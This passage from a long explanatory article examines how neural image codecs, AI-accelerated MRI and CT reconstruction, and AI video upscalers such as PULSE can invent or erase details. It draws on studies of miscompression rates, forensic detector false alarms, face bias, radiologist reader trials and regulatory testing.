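Hofer and Böhme point out that giving the perceptual distance more weight also lets a network deviate from the input and make up details. Details can disappear even without an adversarial term, because training on squared error alone tends to blur them.

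Mentzer and colleagues warned that their decoder could in theory "produce images that are very different from the input" and advised against using it for medical images or important documents, according to an appendix to Hofer and Böhme's later user study. Other developers have published similar warnings, usually in a short passage on limitations, without measuring how often the problem occurs.

### Changes in amplitude, geometry and shape

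Hofer and Böhme define a miscompression as a difference in meaning between an original image, or a detail in it, and the version produced by neural compression. They count the meaning as changed if a person would describe the relevant part in different words. They looked through 552 images from three standard collections, processed with five neural codecs, and found miscompressions from all five.

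They sort the errors by how the picture seems to have changed. **Amplitude** errors change brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail. In one picture, a car's brake lights went dark, even at HiFiC's highest quality setting. In others, a watch display appeared to be off, a church tower lost its cross, and the people in a park disappeared.

**Geometry** errors move, turn or distort something. A French flag came to look like graffiti on the wall behind it, a person's nose and chin pointed in a different direction, and a leaf in the foreground came to look like a crack in the floor. **Shape** errors change an outline. An 8 engraved on a camera lens became a 6, and arrow-shaped traffic lights became round ones, which usually mean drivers may go in any direction.

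Any of these errors can also carry a **symbol** flag, which marks changes to letters, numbers, road signs, religious jewellery and other signs with an agreed meaning. The flag indicates how serious an error may be, because a change of a few pixels matters much more in a number than in a leaf. Hofer and Böhme acknowledge that what counts as a symbol depends on culture. Many real cases combine several types of error.

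Unlike the Xerox scanners, a neural codec can change any part of any picture, and it leaves no identical copies for an investigator to search for.

Decoding a file again doesn't necessarily correct a miscompression. CDC starts from random noise, so it can produce different images from the same file, but the miscompressions persisted when Hofer and Böhme varied the noise. They also found that CDC tends to damage text visibly, which makes its false text less likely to mislead.

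### How often three labelers found them

For a dataset published in 2025, Hofer and Böhme compressed 1,563 images with six neural codecs at two quality levels. Three trained labelers spent ten months comparing the results with the originals. They could switch between the two versions, zoom in and display a map of the differences. They examined 10,828 compressed images and drew a box around each miscompression, for a total of 18,019 boxes.

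The instructions told labelers to ask first whether an object had appeared, disappeared or changed, and then whether that mattered to the meaning of the picture. If both were true, they asked whether the compressed picture hinted at the change and whether a viewer would expect such a change from the visible quality of the area. Labelers marked a purple bag that had turned blue, because nothing around it looked damaged, but not an object that had dissolved into an obviously blurred background. The boxes therefore record something close to hidden content alteration and leave out much of the ordinary damage.

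| Codec | Lower quality: bits per pixel | Images affected | Higher quality: bits per pixel | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, trained on squared error | 0.27 | 47.4% | 1.08 | 3.2% |
| Hyperprior, trained on a perceptual metric | 0.25 | 53.6% | 0.74 | 15.2% |
| HiFiC | 0.15 | 69.2% | 0.44 | 23.9% |
| STF, a codec with attention | 0.26 | 62.8% | 0.52 | 25.7% |
| CDC | 0.25 | 49.4% | 0.63 | 20.1% |
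| JPEG AI | 0.26 | 64.5% | 0.76 | 16.5% |

Hofer and Böhme summarise this as about one image in two at the lower quality and one in five at the higher. The shares are 60% and 18% if every image the labelers examined counts equally. Affected images averaged more than four boxes at the lower quality and about two at the higher.

The boxes were small, typically 40 to 55 pixels wide at the lower quality, in images up to 2,304 pixels wide. Some images had the same error many times. In one picture from JPEG AI, all the red flags vanished. The labelers marked only the first three cases of a repeated error, so the total of 18,019 is too low.

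The share of affected images would probably be lower in an ordinary photo album, though. Before compressing the images, Hofer and Böhme removed 912 that lacked people, text, vehicles, buildings or other details likely to go wrong. They also didn't have any JPEG versions labelled, so the dataset can't show how often JPEG would change the meaning of the same pictures at the same file size.

The two hyperprior codecs seem to offer the clearest comparison in the table, because they share a design but were trained on different measures. One was trained to minimise squared error and the other to maximise MS-SSIM, a perceptual metric that compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. At the higher quality, the MS-SSIM codec altered 15.2% of images and the squared-error codec altered 3.2%.

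But the squared-error version also used nearly 50% more bits (1.08 per pixel against 0.74), and the labelers judged the two codecs on different images. At the lower quality, where the file sizes were nearly equal, the gap shrank to 53.6% against 47.4%. Across all six codecs at the higher quality, the share of affected images falls almost steadily as the number of bits rises. File size therefore probably explains much of the larger gap, though the training metric may well contribute. Hofer and Böhme leave the cause open.

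The same caution applies to HiFiC's 69.2%, because its files were little more than half the size of the others. The 47.4% for the squared-error hyperprior is more surprising, because that codec has no generative decoder. At small file sizes, a codec trained purely for accuracy can still change what a picture shows without an obvious sign.

The labelers often disagreed. To measure this, all three labeled the same 50 images. All three found at least one miscompression in 12 images, none of them found any in 17, and they were divided on the other 21. The share of images with a miscompression is 24% if all three labelers must have found one, 48% if at least two must have, and 66% if one is enough.

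Krippendorff's alpha expresses agreement as a single number:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance. For whole images, α was 0.43. When Hofer and Böhme divided the images into tiles to check whether the labelers had marked the same places, α ranged from 0.48 with four tiles to 0.29 with 256.

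These values are common in research on meaning, but they are modest, and only one person labeled each of the other images. A single box is therefore weak evidence that most people would see a change of meaning, and a difference of a few percentage points between two codecs may be noise. Comparisons between the two quality levels are more reliable because the labelers saw the images in random order under coded file names, so a strict or lenient labeler would have affected both levels about equally.

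### What people make of a changed picture

Hofer and Böhme (2026) then ran a laboratory study with a larger group, 115 computer science students, which they report in *When the Codec Hallucinates*. The students imagined that they had posted a photo online and that another person had come across it on a different platform. Each student compared 12 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the other person's version on the right.

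Six of the 12 images contained a miscompression. The others were three JPEG versions, two neurally compressed versions without a miscompression, and one exact copy as an attention check. Students who noticed a difference rated whether it could lead to misunderstandings, whether it came from deliberate editing, and whether it came from uncontrolled distortion such as compression. They used a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly", which produced 1,131 ratings.

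| Question | Effect of a miscompression, in scale points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Could it cause misunderstandings? | 0.98 higher | 0.86 |
| Was it deliberate editing? | 0.99 higher | 0.78 |
| Was it uncontrolled distortion? | 0.71 lower | 0.64 |

Cohen's d divides an effect by the typical spread of the ratings. A value of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The figures in the table allow for differences between the scenes and between strict and lenient participants.

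The result for editing may matter most in practice. The participants' answers suggest that if a bag is purple in the sender's copy of a photograph and blue in the recipient's, people will suspect retouching before they suspect the file format. Only 32% of the participants had heard of neural compression, although all studied computer science.

Even harmless smoothing can make people suspect deliberate editing. A neural codec smoothed a picture of a person wearing rings without changing its meaning. Every participant who saw that version noticed a difference, and on average they thought deliberate editing was very likely, perhaps because the smoothing resembled a beauty filter.

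The study measures how people judge a difference once they see it. Participants could compare each image with the original, and the researchers cropped the images around the changes and enlarged the smallest. Even so, 15% of the participants missed the people who had vanished from a scene in Paris, and 36% missed a set of open window shades that now looked closed. Ordinary viewers would surely miss more, because they usually receive a photograph without the original.

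Hofer and Böhme picked the 19 scenes by hand to cover a range of errors, and they say a different selection would have made the average effect much stronger or weaker. Most participants saw little risk in the window shades, but ratings were much higher for a smartwatch that looked broken and a house that had lost its door, windows and roof. Some participants were unsure what "misunderstanding" meant, but excluding everyone who raised such concerns did not change the main results.

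JPEG did better on all three questions. Participants thought its flaws less likely to mislead and recognised them more readily as distortion. But the JPEG files were larger, using between 0.61 and 1.35 bits per pixel, while the miscompressed neural versions used between 0.08 and 0.47. The comparison shows that people understand familiar JPEG damage, but not that they would prefer JPEG, or be safer with it, if its files were as small as the neural ones.

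### Genuine photographs that detectors label as fake

Software can make the same mistake as the students. Many programs that look for deepfakes, images that a generative network has made or altered, search for faint regular patterns that such networks leave behind. The patterns probably come from upsampling, in which a network expands a small grid of numbers into a full-size picture. A neural decoder also has to upsample.

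Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, tested nine versions of published detectors on genuine and synthetic images, before and after compression with the JPEG AI reference software. Averaging their results over the nine gives these error rates:

| Version of the images | Genuine images labelled fake | Fakes labelled genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 11% | 28% |
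| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | 72% | 14% |
| JPEG AI, 0.25 bits per pixel | 56% | 20% |
| JPEG AI, 1.0 bits per pixel | 28% | 30% |
| Ordinary JPEG, quality 65 | 7% | 55% |

Ordinary JPEG compression mostly makes detectors miss fake images, because it removes the traces they rely on. They seldom flag genuine photographs as fake. Heavy JPEG AI compression adds similar traces to every image, so detectors catch more fakes but also wrongly flag most genuine photographs.

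Poor picture quality doesn't seem to be the reason, since the compressed images scored well on standard quality measures. Error rates also varied widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. At 1.0 bits per pixel, five of the nine detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of genuine images, while one flagged 97%.

Retraining helps partly. Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector with JPEG AI versions of 20% of its training images. Its false alarm rate fell from 61% to 25% at 0.5 bits per pixel, but only from 96% to 65% at 0.12. The share of uncompressed fakes it missed rose slightly, from 15% to 19%.

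Cannas and colleagues also tested software that maps which part of a picture someone has pasted in. One program, TruFor, scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the original files and 0.37 after the strongest JPEG AI compression. They conclude that JPEG AI interferes with such software considerably more than JPEG does. That is true of the strongest compression, but they set JPEG by its quality number and didn't match file sizes. With JPEG AI at 1.0 bits per pixel, TruFor scored 0.57, almost the same as the 0.58 it scored with JPEG at quality 65.

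The detectors are right that a network produced the pixels, but it is a mistake to treat this as a sign of deception. Cannas and colleagues argue that if most pictures pass through some network, forensic examiners will have to ask what the processing was for. Until the tools can distinguish compression from forgery, an honest photographer could be falsely accused of forgery both by a person who compares two versions of a picture and by a program that examines only one.

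### Faces that drift towards a type

Neural compression may change faces in a consistent direction, so that the errors do not average out over many pictures. *Gone with the Bits*, a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues that Hofer and Böhme describe, found that neural codecs at low file sizes often made African American faces look more Caucasian, while Caucasian faces largely kept their features. Qiu and colleagues gave a few examples and measured the shift by running a trained classifier of facial features on the decoded pictures, so the measured size of the shift depends partly on how well the classifier works.

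The bias also varied with the codec's design. According to Hofer's summary, diffusion models changed skin type the most, while generative networks trained against a discriminator had the strongest bias for eye type. A decoder that fills gaps with whatever was most common in its training data would produce this kind of drift, though other causes are possible. Individual errors can also go against the overall bias, as in one example from the 2025 dataset where JPEG AI darkened a person's skin.

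Hofer and Böhme's own images include faces that seem to have changed age or gender. A family might find such a photograph only slightly odd. But for a police officer trying to identify a stranger, the apparent ethnicity of a small face in a crowd may be one of the few usable details. In the photograph that helped police find a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the relevant part covered just 0.2% of the pixels, and many of the areas that neural codecs changed are smaller than that.

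### What the smaller files are worth

Neural compression has substantial benefits. Mentzer and colleagues showed viewers an original image alongside two compressed versions and asked which version looked closer to the original. Viewers preferred the neural codec HiFiC at 0.237 bits per pixel to BPG, a strong conventional format derived from video compression, even when BPG used 2.1 times as many bits. For a 12-megapixel photograph, those rates give files of about 360 kilobytes for HiFiC and 750 kilobytes for BPG. Viewers also preferred HiFiC to a neural codec trained on squared error that used 1.7 times as many bits.

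This test was fairer than asking which picture looked nicer, because the viewers could compare each picture with the original. But they judged whole crops of 768 by 768 pixels from 20 images, so a codec could rightly win even if it changed a digit, which might cover only a few hundred of a crop's 590,000 pixels.

In the 2264-7668 example, HiFiC reproduced six of the eight digits correctly, where JPEG left hardly anything legible. The HiFiC image is clearly better as a photograph of a street, but it is worse as a record of the number, because a reader cannot tell which two digits are wrong and could act on all eight.

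How much this matters depends on how much data the sender can transmit. If the limit is 159 kilobytes, JPEG also loses the number, and the rest of the image looks worse. A larger file seems to avoid most of the known miscompressions, judging by the difference between the two quality levels in the 2025 dataset. The risk may also vary by kind of image. Hofer cites a study of medical images in scientific work which found that neural compression did not reduce their value as evidence more than conventional compression at the same file size.

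Extremely small files may be less deceptive than moderately small ones, because a viewer would notice many of the errors. According to *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026), existing codecs deform objects into implausible structures, lose important things and abruptly change the meaning of the scene when they run below the range for which their developers reported results. In principle, a better decoder could turn even an empty file into a convincing photograph of something else, so engineers who repair the visible failures without storing more information could make the changes harder to notice.

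Some developers are trying to protect meaning directly. *Diff-ICMH* (2025) adds a loss for semantic consistency to a codec built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and uses tags to guide the reconstruction. Tags may help to ensure that a car is still reconstructed as a car, but the tag "car" applies whether or not the brake lights are on. Giving more bits to the areas that matter could protect smaller details, and JPEG AI has a feature for favouring chosen regions. A person or program would first have to identify those regions, and Hofer and Böhme say that nobody has yet tested whether the feature prevents miscompressions.

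Hofer and Böhme also suggest changes to the apps that send pictures. A service could send a small version by default and fetch a better one when the viewer zooms in, or offer a "view-as-received" button so that senders can check what others will see. Both ideas would make some errors visible, but they require the service to store a larger file, which reduces the savings from compression.

### JPEG AI before its arrival on phones

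JPEG AI became an international standard in February 2025. That July, a post on LinkedIn announced the first implementation of its encoder and decoder on a mobile phone, and members of the standards committee have presented prototypes at conferences. In February 2026, Hofer knew of no user device that had adopted it. The findings on JPEG AI therefore come from laboratory runs of the reference software, not from pictures people had sent each other. Hofer and Böhme's dataset used an early version of that software with all optional tools switched off, so a finished product could do better or worse.

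Computing power is one obstacle. The most demanding of the three decoders in the reference software needs about 216,000 multiplications per pixel, or 2.6 trillion for a 12-megapixel photograph. The lightest needs 8,000 per pixel.

The standard's developers have named public surveillance and autonomous driving as applications. In some of these applications, a program would analyse the compressed data without producing a picture for a person to view. Hofer and Böhme consider neural compression unready for both uses because the saved bandwidth does not justify the risk of a wrongful conviction or a fatal accident. Their judgement seems right for any system that relies on small details such as number plates or traffic lights, at least at the file sizes where half the test images changed.

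JPEG AI, like JPEG and JBIG2, leaves manufacturers some freedom in how they encode files, so a good test result for one maker's encoder would be weak evidence about another's.

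## Medical scanners that reconstruct images with neural networks

A medical scanner records measurements, and software calculates an image from them. Testers can compare a codec's output with the finished picture it started from, but they have no original to compare with a scanner's image.

### Calculating an image from incomplete measurements

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), each measurement gives the strength of one wave pattern across a slice of the body. Broad patterns carry the overall shape and fine patterns carry the edges, much as in JPEG, except that each pattern covers the whole image instead of a small block. The full set of measurements is called k-space. If the set is complete, a standard calculation called the inverse Fourier transform converts it directly into an image. Computed tomography (CT) measures how much of an X-ray beam the body absorbs along many lines at many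 angles, and software calculates how much each point in the body absorbed.

Complete measurements take more time in MRI and more radiation in CT. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) explains that MRI hardware fixes the rate at which a scanner can record lines of k-space, so the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer of them. In CT, measuring from fewer angles or using a weaker beam exposes the patient to less radiation. These changes leave the reconstruction software with fewer or noisier data.

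A row of four pixels is enough to show the problem. Its Fourier transform consists of the four numbers below the pixel values in this table:

| | Bright spot in the third pixel | Dark spot in the first pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100, 100, 140, 100 | 80, 120, 120, 120 |
| Sum of all four | 440 | 440 |
| First minus third | −40 | −40 |
| Second minus fourth | 0 | 0 |
| First − second + third − fourth | 40 | −40 |

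If the scanner skips the last measurement, the two rows give identical data. Setting the missing measurement to zero produces the row 90, 110, 130, 110, which is a blurred compromise between the two.

Scanners could fill in some missing measurements before they had neural networks. Parallel imaging combines the signals of several receiver coils, and compressed sensing assumes that an image has a simple mathematical description. A trained network replaces such hand-written assumptions with ones learned from complete scans. Developers typically delete measurements from these scans and train the network to restore the full image. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) reports that commercial products typically make scans two to four times faster, often by recording a noisier image and removing the noise. It also reports that the makers publish little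 about how these products work.

### What data consistency can check

Software can test a reconstruction by calculating what the scanner would have measured if the image were correct, and comparing this with the actual measurements. This check is called data consistency. Many methods build it into the reconstruction itself and look for the image x that minimises

‖y − Hx‖² + λ·R(x)

where y is the recorded data, H is a model of the scanner, R penalises images that the prior considers unlikely, and λ sets the balance between the two.

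In the four-pixel example, an output of 100, 120, 140, 100 fails the check because it adds up to 460. The bright spot and the dark spot both pass. Every row of the form 90 + t, 110 − t, 130 + t, 110 − t also passes, because only the skipped measurement depends on t.

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to separate hallucinations from other errors. It splits every image into a part that the scanner can measure reliably and a "null" part that it can't. For the row with the bright spot, the measurable part is 90, 110, 130, 110 and the null part is 10, −10, 10, −10. Anyone with the scanner data can check the measurable part, but checking the null part requires the true image, which a hospital doesn't have.

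Bhadra and colleagues tried the method on simulated MRI with a third of the measurements, using a network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. The network hallucinated less than two methods that don't learn from other scans when tested on 69 further adult images. It lost this advantage on 69 images of children with epilepsy, taken with different scanners. All three methods also produced one false structure that they don't classify as a hallucination, because it came from noise in the measurements and not from a prior. Data consistency would not have removed it, because the measurements themselves were wrong.

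The null part can contain medically important details. Iagaru and colleagues took a brain scan and pasted in a pineal cyst from another patient, keeping only the part of the cyst that would be nearly invisible to a scanner recording an eighth of the data. The cyst still looked realistic in the full image, but a standard network produced almost the same reconstruction with and without it, and neither reconstruction showed a cyst. When they tried a larger mass, its measurable part was too big to ignore, so no method whose output matched the data could have falsely added that mass. How well data consistency protects against a false or missing lesion depends on the lesion and on which measurements the scanner skipped.

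### Vanishing symbols and invented vessels

The early evidence came from research models. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT in three ways.

Researchers first searched for tiny changes to the input that would alter the output as much as possible. With a network called Deep MRI, a change too small to see produced artefacts that a doctor might not have recognised as artefacts. A compressed-sensing method given the same altered data was unaffected.

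The researchers also added small playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images, as stand-ins for details such as a small tumour. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them, and an MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly. Another MRI network, Deep MRI, preserved them, although its training images contained no such symbols.

Finally, they gave five of the networks more measurements than in training. Three produced worse images, one stopped improving, and only Deep MRI improved as expected. This matters because some scanners let the operator choose how much data to skip for each scan.

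A reasonable objection to the result with tiny changes is that a search algorithm designed them to do as much damage as possible, while noise in a real scanner isn't designed at all. Haller considers noise of exactly this kind "vanishingly unlikely" in practice and cites later work in which networks withstood such attacks fairly well. However, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) shows that designed disturbances resembling random noise still make current generative models hallucinate, though it doesn't show how often this happens by chance. The result with the symbols is more relevant to patients, because a small structure that the network has never seen is exactly what a doctor may be looking for.

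The 2020 fastMRI challenge came closer to clinical use. The organisers removed three quarters or seven eighths of the measurements from complete brain scans and asked teams to restore the images. They ranked the results by structural similarity (SSIM), on which a perfect match scores 1. SSIM is a single-scale version of the MS-SSIM metric used to train one of the neural codecs. Six radiologists then examined a selection of images from the best teams.

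The radiologists found that some networks had invented anatomy. One had added a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another had added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. Some networks had also made an abnormality look like a normal vessel or fold of the brain, which is arguably worse, because a radiologist has no reason to re-examine anatomy that looks normal.

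These images had high SSIM scores. A false vessel, like a swapped digit, covers too few pixels to change the score much. The score was still useful for comparing teams, since in 16 of 18 cases the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best rating. With a quarter of the data, the radiologists sometimes saw little difference between the best three teams. With an eighth, several radiologists said none of the images would be acceptable.

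### Faster scans in hospitals

Slow scans can also harm patients. People have to lie still in a narrow tube, and movement blurs the image. Some can't tolerate a full examination, and long waiting lists delay diagnoses. A fair assessment therefore compares the network's errors with those of ordinary scans, which also miss lesions. Haller describes a study of 7,346 examinations in which one acceleration tool cut scanning time by up to 53%.

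There is good evidence that moderate acceleration preserves what radiologists usually need. Muckley and colleagues cite a study that found knee scans accelerated fourfold to be clinically interchangeable with standard ones. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compares 113 pairs of scans from 26 patients, made with and without Deep Resolve, a Siemens product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Four neuroradiologists rated the images without knowing which were which. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, two neuroradiologists gave scans with simulated twofold acceleration similar scores to standard scans. One read images from 80 patients and the other from 21.

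Better reconstruction may also reduce false positives. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compares a newer learned method with an older one. With the newer method, three readers' false positives fell from 95 to 72, 166 to 133, and 71 to 39, with no significant change in the share of real metastases they found. Both methods used trained networks, so these figures don't measure how either compares with conventional reconstruction.

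Even a product that works well overall can produce high-quality images that contain errors. According to Siemens Healthineers' product page, *Deep Resolve Boost* works from raw scanner data, offers three strengths of noise removal and allows a full knee examination in two minutes. In a comparison by Hakim and colleagues, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, accelerated brain scans made with the product were at least as good as standard ones in 95.7% of cases, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations showed no lesion there.

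Iagaru and colleagues take this as a sign that hallucinations are not rare. The figure doesn't quite support that, because "artefact" covers many kinds of flaw, and a faster recording can cause some of them without any network. For example, Haller describes an accelerated scan of the lower spine that showed something like a tumour, while a standard scan several days later looked normal. The shortened recording probably caused the tumour-like appearance, perhaps by changing how the fluid around the nerves looked.

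Haller suggests that radiologists can catch hallucinations by checking whether a structure also appears in neighbouring slices and other types of scan. Hakim and colleagues ruled out the false lesions this way. The check works less well when a lesion has disappeared from the image, because nothing prompts the radiologist to look elsewhere. It could also fail if software reconstructs several types of scan together, because details could leak from one type into another. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) recommends joint reconstruction as a way to reduce hallucinations, but only with measures to prevent this leakage.

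### How an average can hide a missed lesion

van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, had eight experienced radiologists read scans from 120 patients, of whom 25 had clinically significant cancer. They simulated faster scans by discarding data from complete recordings, and a network with built-in data consistency reconstructed the images. Sixfold acceleration would have cut the scan from between three and nine minutes to between half a minute and a minute and a half.

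| | Standard | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the accelerated scan alone | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy with a second, standard-speed type of scan | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Overall image quality, from 1 to 4 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

Accuracy here is the probability that a radiologist gives a patient with cancer a higher suspicion score than a patient without it. Guessing would give a value of 0.5.

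The drop from 0.86 to 0.80 was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and van Lohuizen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is preserved. That conclusion is too strong, because the study is compatible with both no loss and a serious one. Their direct estimate of the loss at sixfold acceleration is 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. To demonstrate equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, then show that the whole interval stays within that limit. Van Lohuizen and colleagues do acknowledge the downward trend and call for further trials.

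The radiologists were, if anything, less accurate with the accelerated images than with the standard ones, yet they rated the accelerated images slightly better. Ratings of image quality are therefore weak evidence that a scan still shows the cancer.

Even a proper equivalence result can miss a rare failure. Suppose a network erases a type of tumour that makes up one in 50 cancers. A study with 25 cancers has a 60% chance (0.98 to the power of 25) of containing no such tumour. A larger study can also hide the loss if other results improve, as in this invented example with 1,000 lesions:

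| | Standard scan finds | Accelerated scan finds |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary lesions | 855 (90%) | 874 (92%) |
| 50 very small lesions | 30 (60%) | 11 (22%) |
| All 1,000 | 885 (88.5%) | 885 (88.5%) |

The total is identical, but the accelerated scan misses most of the very small lesions.

Haller reviewed 93 published studies of commercial tools, with more than 12,000 patients in total, and found that few had looked for altered image content. Of the 93 studies, 87 rated image quality by eye, but only 27 clearly analysed small lesions. The manufacturers supplied the list of studies, so unfavourable results may be missing.

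In one of the studies that did look, accelerated scans of 33 patients missed five of 94 brain metastases, and lesions under 4 millimetres were more likely to be missed. Haller blames this partly on an unusual scanning protocol. The review also includes a patient whose tiny probable metastases were visible on a standard scan, absent from a follow-up with a commercial acceleration tool, and visible again on a later standard scan. Finding one more small metastasis can change the treatment of a patient who has no others, though it may make little difference for someone with many large ones.

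Haller concludes that hallucinations are probably rare at two- to fourfold acceleration and that nobody has reported them with commercial tools under recommended protocols. This may well be right, but so few studies have looked at small lesions that the lack of reports is only modestly reassuring. Doctors can also disagree about what a changed image means. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* found that learned reconstruction after brain surgery occasionally changed individual raters' opinion on whether any tumour remained. Every group of specialists preferred the new images, but that doesn't show which opinion was correct.

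### Clearance, updates and the missing comparison

Manufacturers usually get built-in reconstruction software cleared as a new scanning option or as an amendment to the scanner's existing approval. According to Haller, most such options fall in the FDA's class II or the European class IIa, the middle of the risk scale. In the United States, the maker of a class II device must normally show that it is as safe and effective as a comparable product already on the market. A later change requires a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, although the FDA can approve a plan for specified changes in advance.

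Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who are FDA employees but not writing on the agency's behalf, argue in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* that the usual performance tests are not designed to find invented anatomy. Scores such as SSIM can miss it, as they did in the fastMRI challenge. Bench tests use objects with simple discs, wires or bars, which reveal little about how a network will reconstruct a patient's bowel. Reader studies test for particular lesions, but hallucinations are unpredictable.

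Their own method compares small patches of a network's output with the same patches from a complete scan. For each level of detail q, it calculates the correlation

FRC(q) = Σ f₁·f₂\* / √(Σ|f₁|² · Σ|f₂|²)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two patches' wave components at that level and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. Identical patches score 1. Broad shapes nearly always agree and the finest detail is mostly noise, so the method flags a patch if the correlation drops too early, at a medium level of detail.

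Kc and colleagues tested this method on a research network that enlarged coarse CT images fourfold and had turned a single loop of bowel into two in one place. The method flagged 3.7% of about 12,000 patches when the images resembled the training data, and 6.5% when a different setting had made the images sharper. The flagged patches are only suspected hallucinations, and the method missed some obvious cases. The researchers set its threshold using five images from the same patient they tested it on. Its main practical limit is that it needs a complete scan for comparison, so it can help a developer or regulator before clearance but can't check a hospital's accelerated scan.

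Haller points out that accelerated scans typically replace the older, longer ones in hospitals, so there is usually no complete scan for comparison. With software built into the scanner, radiologists often can't see the data that went into the network and may not know that the network is running. Separate programs that enhance finished images let radiologists compare the image before and after enhancement, but not with a complete scan. Haller warns that radiologists may nevertheless be held responsible for judging whether the software works.

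An update elsewhere in the system can also affect a network that hasn't changed. In the fastMRI challenge, teams trained their models on Siemens scans and then had to process scans from GE and Philips machines. The GE scanners had removed some extra samples before saving the raw data, and because of this difference alone, many models didn't work until their developers adapted them.

These changes can also affect other medical software. Regulators cleared most programs that measure brain volume based on standard scans. Haller describes a study of multiple sclerosis patients in which accelerated scans made the whole brain measure 0.9% smaller and the thalamus, a structure deep inside it, 4% larger. A healthy adult's brain shrinks by about 1% a year. If a hospital switched to accelerated scanning between a patient's two annual scans, the software could report nearly a year's extra shrinkage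 that hadn't happened.

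## AI upscaling of footage by platforms, investigators and litigants

Software that upscales a finished video, enlarging and sharpening the picture, usually has less information to work from than medical reconstruction software, which uses the scanner's own measurements. The camera has already smoothed and compressed the video, and a messaging app may have shrunk it further.

Whoever upscales footage knows it has been altered, but the output is an ordinary video file. A juror or social media user who sees it later may mistake it for the original recording, in which case the alteration is hidden from them.

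### Interpolating, merging and predicting

Suppose a recorded row contains two neighbouring pixels with brightness 40 and 200, and the software has to turn them into eight:

| Method | The eight new pixels | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, 200 | copies of the closest recorded pixel |
| Linear interpolation | 40, 40, 60, 100, 140, 180, 200, 200 | weighted averages of the recorded pixels |
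| AI upscaler, one possible result | 0, 0, 0, 160, 200, 200, 200, 200 | patterns learned from other pictures |
| AI upscaler, another possible result | 40, 40, 40, 40, 255, 255, 255, 35 | patterns learned from other pictures |

Nearest neighbour leaves visible blocks and linear interpolation leaves a soft edge, but anyone with the original can repeat either calculation and get the same numbers. Of the two AI results, one moves the edge to the left and the other adds a dark line at the right. Both fit the recording because each group of four pixels still averages 40 or 200.

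Investigators can get real extra detail by merging several frames, as phones do. *Forensic Video Analytic Software* (2024) describes a tool that does this for blurred faces from security cameras. Methods of this kind look for the image x that minimises

Σₖ ‖Hₖx − yₖ‖₁ + λ·R(x)

where yₖ is the k-th recorded frame, Hₖ shifts, blurs and shrinks x as the camera would have done for that frame, and R penalises roughness while tolerating sharp edges. The prior R is simple and contains no faces. A fixed security camera has no hand tremor, though, so the small shifts between frames have to come from the subject's own movement, and heavy compression may already have removed the differences.

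Developers train an AI upscaler to turn deliberately shrunk, blurred and compressed clips back into the sharp originals. A video upscaler typically also aligns and combines neighbouring frames, so some of the detail it adds may be real. The finished frame doesn't show which details came from other frames and which from the training data.

In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch advises defence lawyers to look for a clue that still pictures lack, which is tattoos, logos or jewellery that change shape from frame to frame. This can happen when software guesses each frame afresh. Other signs are waxy skin and clear white teeth in what was a blurred, closed mouth. Footage without these signs may still have been upscaled, Resch adds. A better upscaler keeps its guesses consistent between frames, which removes the flicker but doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

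### PULSE and the many faces behind one blur

The best-known early warning came from PULSE, a face upscaler that researchers at Duke University published in 2020. It could turn a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, so each recorded pixel became 4,096. PULSE didn't sharpen the input directly. It searched among the faces that a generative network could produce for one that would look like the input when shrunk:

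minimise ‖D(G(z)) − y‖

Here y is the small picture, G(z) is the face that the network produces from a list of numbers z, and D shrinks that face to the size of y. Many people look nearly identical at 16 by 16 pixels, so the search could find a face that matches y but shows the wrong person.

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated but still recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. People who tried it on other well-known faces reported similar results. The output met PULSE's criterion because, when shrunk, it roughly matched the pixelated input. The network was trained on a collection of photographs in which white people were heavily represented.

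Imbalanced training data may be only part of the explanation. A method that always picks the most typical face can amplify the imbalance, just as always choosing the likelier digit turned every smudge into a 6. After the criticism, PULSE's creators added a warning that it produces imaginary people and can't help identify anyone.

### YouTube's processing of Shorts

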